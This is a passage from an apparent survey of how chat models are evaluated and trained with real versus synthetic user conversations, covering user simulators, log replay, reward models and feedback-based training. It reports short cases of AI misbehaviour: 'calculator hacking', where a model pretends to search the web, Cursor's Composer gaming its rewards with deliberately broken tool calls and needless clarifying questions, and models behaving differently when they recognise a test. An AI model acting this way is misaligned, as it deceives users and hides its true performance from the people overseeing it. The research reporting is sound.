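Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. The keyword set's average is close to that of the real queries, but the set has almost no one-word queries, so testing with it would be unlikely to show that a service handles them badly.

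Real questions also tend to be vaguer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found model-written questions more specific and technical in three collections, but not in SQuAD, where people had written very specific questions about a passage in front of them. So it matters why someone wrote a question, as well as whether the writer was human. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) similarly found that people who wrote online shopping searches from a persona card used a first-person style that set their queries apart from real traffic. Models came closest to real traffic when their instructions specified both a personality and a clipped way of writing.

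Model-written and real questions also differ in topic. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions for a student information service with questions that people supplied in a survey before its launch. The survey questions clustered on a few pages about topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines, and nearly half needed live information or a refusal. The generated questions came from existing documents, so they always had an answer. But real questions can make a bad system look good. A system that returned the same five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the survey questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

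Reading prompts one at a time won't reveal these differences, because every prompt in a set can be believable even when the set as a whole has the wrong mix of lengths and topics. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people ranked real prompts as the most likely to be written by a human in 39.2% of cases and model-written ones in 36.1%.

### Do the two kinds rank models alike?

Whether model-written prompts can replace real ones depends partly on which model writes them. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared model rankings on human-written and synthetic benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.923 when Llama-4-Maverick wrote the synthetic questions and 0.742 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. In one failed case, GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%.

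*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) reports that its model-written version of CondaQA, a reading test about negation, did not preserve the ranking of models. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which model-written search queries led to different evaluation results than people's queries, even though the model-written ones had more varied syntax.

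Most of these comparisons use questions with a correct answer, so they provide little evidence about open-ended requests such as the landlord letter, where the ranking also depends on the judge.

### How does a simulated user work?

Some tasks take a whole conversation, and a chat log doesn't contain the user's replies to a new model's answers. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. It receives a goal that the tested model can't see, writes the first message, and responds to each answer.

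The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks for customer-service agents:

1. The simulator gets instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, along with the customer's constraints.
2. It talks to the agent, which can look up and change records but has to follow company policy.
3. A program compares the final database with the one expected result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent passes only if both are right.

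Like its predecessor τ-bench, τ²-bench checks the final state of the database. According to Li and colleagues, UserBench measures how many of the simulated user's preferences the agent uncovers.

Tests of personalisation often invent the user's whole history. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to help create 100 fictional users with 1,300 preferences and long chat histories. The researchers then ask a model for advice and check whether it follows the relevant preference. Because they invented the users, they know what each one prefers. Real logs seldom show this so clearly. But invented tests can contain unintended clues. In this test, when a user dislikes something, all three wrong options in a multiple-choice question include it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the user.

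*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 model-written questions, checked by people, to test whether assistants overuse what they remember about a user. Assistants with memory often brought up personal details needlessly, repeated themselves or agreed with false claims. They scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without memory. These results show that the problem exists, but only real users could say how much it bothers them.

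### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulated user's place across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with a simulator.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, while people often started with a vague request for help. When something went wrong, simulators more often tried another approach politely, and people more often complained.

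To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues compared how often each behaviour occurred:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The similarity score compares how often a simulated user and real people do something. It is the lower of the two rates divided by their average, times 100, so equal rates score 100. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its turns were short messages, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives about 48.

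An overall index combines many such scores with measures of whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates conversations as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be their mistakes, since a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong record.

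In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can understate or overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with GPT-4o as the agent. On the tasks GPT-4o had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time.

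Part of the first gap may be due to chance, because a task counted as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded on a sixth. Across all six levels, the success rate was 45.2% with Americans and 50% in simulation, so comparing only the averages misses most of the error.

Simulated users also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised the same agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

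The people in both studies were playing a role. A customer with their own money at stake might be less patient or know more about the order, so neither study measures the gap between simulators and real customers.

### Would training on real users help?

Most user simulators are assistant models instructed to act like a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistants are a poor starting point because they are trained to be thorough and cooperative. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised each user's goal in general terms. UserLM-8b then learned to use the goal and the conversation so far to predict each user message and when the user would leave.

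A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM's messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's imitations. UserLM also made the test harder. As an assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and coding tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. UserLM revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the task. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

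Zhou and colleagues' results support that suspicion. UserLM scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. WildChat users are not shop customers, which may explain part of the poor result. Better instructions are not an easy fix, since one simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks when Zhou and colleagues rewrote its prompt to reflect their findings.

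### Do tests of reward models need real users?

A test of a reward model usually checks whether it gives the better of two answers the higher score, but developers want to know whether it will train a good chat model.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how much people like the chat models trained with it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines votes from Chatbot Arena with questions whose answers a program can check. They used several reward models to label training pairs, trained a copy of the same small Llama model on each set with DPO, and entered the copies in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the human votes predicted well which copies visitors would prefer, while scores on RewardBench, an older test built largely from existing datasets, predicted this poorly. This is a good argument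 for using real votes, but the experiment covered one small model and one training method, and it showed only that old votes predict new ones.

RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on real prompts, but its labels come from programs, judge models and manual checks rather than users. It therefore mostly covers correctness and safety, not what users liked. Most of the prompts come from unpublished WildChat conversations, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. On most questions, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The scores predicted well how useful a reward model was for picking the best of several answers. They were less accurate at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the chat model had the same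 origin.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

A company with recent logs can test a new model on them before release. OpenAI first described this approach in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the full method:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message.
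2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a judge model to count known kinds, which gives a forecast of how common each will be.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's existing test covers only prohibited content, and on those categories replay was right in 92% of cases and the existing test in 54%. Because the existing test also uses real prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, the result is evidence that a representative sample works better than a selection of hard cases, but it is not direct evidence about synthetic prompts.

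For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, across several releases.

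Replay also makes a test harder to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional evaluations. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, so more natural synthetic prompts might also be harder to recognise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used replay to forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about as much prohibited content as GPT-5.5, except that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and bad answers about mental health would fall. OpenAI had changed its replay system since making its forecasts for GPT-5.5, so it could not fairly check them. This is a weakness because checking the forecasts afterwards is the main reason to trust them.

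Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents.

Replaying an agent's work is difficult even with private logs, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. OpenAI has another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, so the replay is partly synthetic. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results, a judge model could barely distinguish simulated results from real ones.

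Replay also can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. A judge doesn't need that reaction to spot a false claim about a web search, but its absence makes satisfaction hard to judge, as it does in UXBench.

### When is a synthetic test enough?

Synthetic tests are the better choice for rare dangers. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so testers have to construct situations that might provoke it. Simulated users also work well for testing whether a model can do something at all, such as remember a preference.

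Synthetic tests may also be enough for a rough ranking. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often GPT-5.4 found fault with their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. But scores on both tests followed a similar trend over time, so differences between older and newer models could account for much of the agreement.

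A claim about real users, such as the share of customers an agent can help, needs evidence from people. To keep the cost down, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare many agents using simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. Those people should include the groups the agent will serve, because Seshadri and colleagues found differences between dialects.

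## How is a model trained on the conversations users have with it?

The user with the broken heating replied that the model's letter was far too long and that they got on well with their landlord. The simplest way to train on that reply is to record only that the user complained about the letter. A developer can also have a model rewrite the letter as the user asked and train on both versions. The most detailed method compares how probable each word of the letter is before and after the model reads the complaint, which shows where the letter went wrong.

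### Rewarding praise and penalising complaints

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. In a chat log, one user praises an answer and another complains about an answer to something else. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer. Leaving out the weights that balance the two groups, its loss is:

$$\text{loss for a praised answer} = 1-\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - z\right]\right)$$

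$$\text{loss for a criticised answer} = 1-\sigma\left(\beta\left[z - \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The symbols mean the same as in DPO, except for $z$, which is the average log-ratio over the model's own answers. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference, so a praised answer has to gain more probability than the model's answers typically have. Every loss starts at 0.50. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z$ is still close to 0, making the landlord letter a quarter as probable lowers its loss to 0.47.

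Because $\sigma$ levels off, an answer far from $z$ in either direction has less influence on the next update. This can limit the damage from wrong labels, which helps when a detector picks out the praise and complaints and many of its picks are wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried KTO on the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first used SFT to train Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to chat, on 8,448 answers that users had praised. They then added complaints to the data and applied KTO. Complaints outnumbered praise about 15 to one, so they used only a sample of the complaints that an answer was wrong. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

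| Training | Eurus reward model | FsfairX reward model | GPT-4 | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on random conversations | 64% | 68% | 75% | – |
| SFT on praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% | 77% |
| SFT on praised answers, then KTO | 74% | 75% | 79% | – |

Feedback accounts for only a small part of the 79% win rate. The original model only continues text, so training it on any conversations helps a lot. Choosing praised answers instead of random ones added 3 to 6 points, and KTO added another 1 to 4.

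No person judged the KTO model, and the automatic judges were not always reliable. When the same team trained a much smaller model on praised answers, the annotator preferred the trained version in 69% of cases, but the Eurus reward model scored it higher in only 31%. The judges agreed more on the 7-billion-parameter model, but a gain of a few points is still weak evidence that the complaints helped.

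### Rewriting the answer the user disliked

KTO would treat "too long" and "too short" as the same complaint. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), developed by Jin and colleagues, uses what the user said. Both of its versions begin by asking a model to write a "persona", a list of up to five points about how a user likes to be answered, based on that user's past messages.

The first version, user-guided rewrites, starts from follow-ups in which a user tries again and gives feedback. The model revises its earlier answer using that feedback. It is instructed not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, and to stay within safety rules even if the user wanted otherwise. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

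The second version, user-based rewards, also works for requests that the user didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and an existing reward model scores them, taking the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

Both versions train with DPO and add the persona, $u$, to everything the model reads:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,u)}{p_0(y_w\mid x,u)} - \log\frac{p(y_l\mid x,u)}{p_0(y_l\mid x,u)}\right]\right)$$

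Suppose one tenant prefers the short note and another, with the same request, prefers the long letter. In ordinary DPO, these two pairs train the model toward opposite preferences. With personas, the model can learn to write briefly for people who like brevity and at length for the others. A persona won't usually contain one-off facts, such as being on good terms with the landlord, so a rewrite that relies on such a fact still teaches the model to guess.

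### How much of the gain comes from the feedback?

To test the trained model, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark, UserEval, from 100 WildChat users. They held back each user's last five conversations and had the trained model answer every message in them. OpenAI's o3 played the user and chose between the new answer and ChatGPT's original one. The table also shows scores on two standard benchmarks, with AlpacaEval's corrected for length.

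| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | UserEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards that use the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Guided rewrites raised the UserEval score by 19.5 points, but the model gained 13.8 points when it wrote new answers without seeing the feedback or its first attempt. The feedback therefore added about 6 points. On the two standard benchmarks, the feedback and the persona each added about one point or less. The persona's small effect is not surprising, since those benchmarks have no user history to match.

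UserEval may also favour RLHI, because its judge summarises each user's preferences with the same instructions the researchers used to write the personas for training. Adding the persona to the prompt during the test raised the score for guided rewrites further, to 54.9, but the model then followed instructions slightly less well.

In a human study, ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the models improved. But the participants did not compare the RLHI models with the models trained without feedback or personas, so the study can't show that users' messages caused the improvement.

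The most important result comes from removing the quality filter. For guided rewrites, the filter drops any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original. It also drops pairs whose original answer was short or scored badly, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, because vague prompts tend to produce them. With the filter, training raised the UserEval score by 23.4 points and the average of the two standard benchmarks by 17.7. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. (The first two figures don't quite match the main results, which imply gains of 19.5 to 22.4 points on UserEval and 22.1 on the standard benchmarks, but the contrast is much larger than the discrepancy.)

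The model learned far more from rewrites made without user feedback, which apparently went through the same filter, than from unfiltered rewrites made with feedback. Jin and colleagues conclude that feedback from real conversations is too noisy to use unfiltered, because it includes harmful requests and complaints that contradict the user's own instructions. That is probably right, but the filter also selects better prompts, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of removing noisy feedback. Either way, RLHI depends heavily on a reward model that can already score answers roughly correctly.

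In other comparisons, training on preference pairs worked better than imitating only the preferred answers, and a dataset from 1,268 users worked better than one of the same size from ten heavy users.

RLHI also raised average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 26.5% to 31.8%, using feedback from simulated users. They pointed to errors that annotators had already marked in 10,000 mathematics solutions. The result shows that a model can learn from accurate hints without seeing the corrected solution. Ordinary users may not supply such hints, since someone who asks a chat model for help with a proof often can't say which step fails.

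### Finding the words that went wrong

RLHI still needs a model to rewrite each answer and a reward model to check the result. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. Its method, self-distillation, trains a model to give the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's next message in advance.

For each answer in a log, the model calculates the probability of every token twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the follow-up, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. The model does not write anything new. The training signal for token $i$ is the log-ratio:

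$$A_i = \log\frac{p(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the follow-up, $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more probable and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less probable, in proportion to the size of $A_i$.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

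| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped there. The later words are penalised little, since each word's probability depends on the words before it, and "is" is an obvious continuation of "YES, water". The word "YES" is even rewarded slightly. KTO would have penalised the whole answer, including the correct part.

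If a follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same and the model should learn almost nothing. The researchers found this when a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4. When the user asked for a more formal version of the email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large penalties. This helps if the user always writes formal emails, but a model that serves everyone would also become more formal with people who would have preferred the first version.

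The paper gives a theoretical argument that self-distillation maximises the user's hidden satisfaction. The argument relies on the assumptions that the model treats the follow-up as evidence, as a Bayesian would, and that users tend to send follow-ups that reflect well on the answer. The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and they fit complaints badly. A user is much more likely to send "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer than after a plain YES, so a Bayesian who saw that message would consider the wordy answer more probable. In practice the method seems to work because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance, so the evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

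### What self-distillation achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 50,000 follow-ups from 14,000 WildChat conversations. For the main test they used WildFeedback, a subset selected for signs of feedback, and repeated the test on one model with random conversations. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

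| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
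| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark after training on the selected conversations, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Training on random conversations helped less and slightly lowered the score on hard prompts. Still, the raw logs did little harm, even though the method had no reward model to filter them.

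Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, 8 points, but got worse on hard prompts, which are mostly coding and mathematics. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting follow-ups. This could explain the loss, but it fits poorly with the gain. Two Olmo models gained only about one point each on AlpacaEval.

These results can't show whether using more of the user's message produces a better model, because the studies started from different models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started from a model that could not chat, Jin and colleagues from an older chat model with low scores, and Kleine Buening and colleagues from newer models with less room to improve. The self-distillation paper also compares its method only with SFT.

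The same paper tested whether a model can adapt to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual and simple answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, it won over 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model adapted again. Another Qwen model played the user and judged the answers. It was told to comment only on the preferences in its profile, whereas real users are much less consistent and mostly talk about the task.

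### When the follow-up contains no correction

A message such as "thanks, looks good" is a clear verdict but doesn't show which words to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines self-distillation with an ordinary reward. A judge model reads each follow-up and votes on whether the answer was good, bad or neither. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, and training compares the token probabilities with and without the hint.

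The researchers counted how many sessions a model needed before its first answers suited three simulated users who shared it: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Combining the reward with distillation took 10.3 sessions on average, the reward alone 14.1 and distillation alone 29.7. Distillation was probably slow because only some messages contain a correction. Mem0, a tool that stores notes about users without retraining the model, took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, the combination took 15.0 sessions and Mem0 15.1, so training was not meaningfully faster. The users' preferences were also very simple. The teaching assistant, for example, wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback on each piece of homework.

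Self-distillation can also become unstable. A hint sometimes makes a token thousands of times more or less probable, and one such token can dominate an update. Wang and colleagues cap the log-ratio to prevent this. In one test with tools, answers grew longer during training. By the end, half of them reached the length limit without the cap, and a fifth did with it.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that too much hindsight can harm training. Showing the model a complete successful attempt at a task could make the trained agent worse than the untrained one. Training then rewarded the agent for copying that attempt, even when another action was right at that point. To avoid this, the paper reduces the later events to short feedback on a single step.

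### The answers came from other models

Public logs pose a problem for all three methods because the users were reacting to older models. The answers are off-policy, and the logs contain no reactions to the new model's own mistakes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained on the original answers unchanged. Jin and colleagues had Llama write new answers, but the users' follow-ups were about the original ones and no longer fit. For example, if a user complained that ChatGPT's letter was too long and Llama's is already short, shortening Llama's letter in response may cut something the user needed.

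Kleine Buening and colleagues' method should use answers the model has just written, but they used old ChatGPT answers and accepted a biased approximation. Correcting the bias would require the probability ChatGPT gave each token, which OpenAI has not released. The researchers tried to estimate these probabilities with a model trained to imitate the logged answers, but this made little difference.

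Imitating the old answers works worse. When the same team used SFT to train Qwen3-4B on the logged answers, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. The paper reports substantial declines on the other benchmarks too. A strong new model generally gains little from copying GPT-3.5, especially in conversations selected because many of the users were dissatisfied.

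A developer can get around the problem by training a reward model on the old reactions and using it to score new answers. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations, has Llama-3.1-8B write new answers, and uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as preference pairs. The resulting model improved significantly and beat one trained with ArmoRM, an existing reward model. This approach depends on the reward model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones on the same prompt. In the UXBench Pro test, a reward model trained on single likes and dislikes could barely do that, so a developer should test for this ability before using a reward model this way.

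### Training on live conversations

A company with its own users can avoid old answers by training on conversations with its current model. Cursor, a coding tool, does this with its agent Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version.
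2. It converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has got worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rewards are so noisy that each update still needs a very large batch, and older data would make it easier to push a behaviour too far. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. These modest gains come from Cursor's own account, which does not explain how the company calculates the rewards.

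Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards, but a company without close monitoring could release several worse versions in a day.

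Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a slower cycle. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, each new version learned partly from users' conversations with earlier ones. Most of the reward still came from trained annotators who compared answers, because the team found signals from users' behaviour too noisy.

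Meta's experiments give the best direct evidence that old conversations are less useful. Meta trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Both copies wrote new answers, so only the preceding conversations differed. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user, and people used it slightly more regularly (1.6%). Engagement is not the same as quality, but the comparison shows that replacing old answers doesn't fully solve the problem if the rest of the conversation is old.

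Reward models also went out of date. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches. Some of this drop may be because the model had already trained on data from the September batch. Retraining it with each new batch restored its accuracy without making it noticeably worse on the older ones.

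### Can a model keep learning for months?

Repeated training has a further risk because each version of the model helps produce the data for the next. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) reports that a personal agent kept its gains from nightly updates, but the test covered four days with one synthetic user. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small Qwen3 models through 127 simulated deployments of up to a year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful.

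Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried using a separate model as the judge, which read only the user's request and reaction. One version mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five deployments on a shopping task collapsed after training on the first night's failures. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five deployments stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the models were no better than those that judged their own work.

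Across 97 two-week shopping deployments, a larger share of failed attempts among the training examples strongly predicted worse performance at the end (rank correlation −0.81). The users were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so a large model that learns from millions of people might be more stable.

A larger model would not fix the problem Kongsilp found in customer-service tasks. The simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed the right record, and some thanked it after it had failed. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures of this kind.

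## Does user feedback train better models than synthetic preferences?

In the most direct comparison so far, models trained on users' complaints usually scored slightly higher than models trained on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. Language models wrote the preferred answers in both datasets. Other researchers separated the effect of the complaints from that of the prompts and found that the complaints sometimes made the trained model worse.

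### How WildFeedback turns complaints into pairs

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities released *WildFeedback* in 2024 and published it at a leading language-processing conference in July 2026. They used GPT-4o to build preference pairs from WildChat:

1. GPT-4o reads 148,715 conversations of more than one turn and checks each user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from SPUR. It finds dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations.
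2. It summarises what each dissatisfied user wanted, such as concise and direct answers.
3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o writes the preferred answer, with the summary and a reminder to be safe in its instructions.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In the landlord conversation, the page-long letter would be the rejected answer, and a new, shorter letter written by GPT-4o would be the preferred one. The tenant supplied the request and the complaint but never saw the new letter. The researchers call such pairs "semi-synthetic".

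They also made an on-policy version for each model they trained, in which that model writes both answers. It is given the summary when writing the preferred answer but not the rejected one.

GPT-4o checked 500 samples by comparing the two answers in each pair against the user's wishes. It chose the preferred answer more than 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written that answer, but only about half the time when a small model had. The team removed the on-policy pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 per model, but kept all the pairs with GPT-4o's answers. In a substantial minority of those pairs, GPT-4o's own judgement was therefore that the preferred answer was no better than the rejected one.

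### The contest with UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback's original answers come from old models, so the team kept only its prompts and generated new pairs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts and chose the better one. In the on-policy version, the small model wrote five answers, GPT-4o chose the best, and one of the other four became the rejected answer. The team trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for length.

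| Model, and who wrote the new answers | AlpacaEval before | After UltraFeedback | After WildFeedback | Arena-Hard before | After UltraFeedback | After WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, itself | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Phi 3, GPT-4o | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3, itself | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
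| Qwen 2, itself | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen 2, GPT-4o | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |

On each benchmark, training on UltraFeedback raised scores by about 8 points on average, and training on WildFeedback raised them by about 10. Either dataset therefore gave most of the gain. WildFeedback did better in 19 of 24 comparisons, including those on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate. The researchers say it did so "consistently", which is a little too strong. They give no margins of error, and many of the gaps are under two points.

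Even if the lead were reliable, users' judgements might not be the cause, because the prompts also differ. WildFeedback's prompts average 929 tokens and often include earlier turns, while UltraFeedback's average 159 tokens and are single requests.

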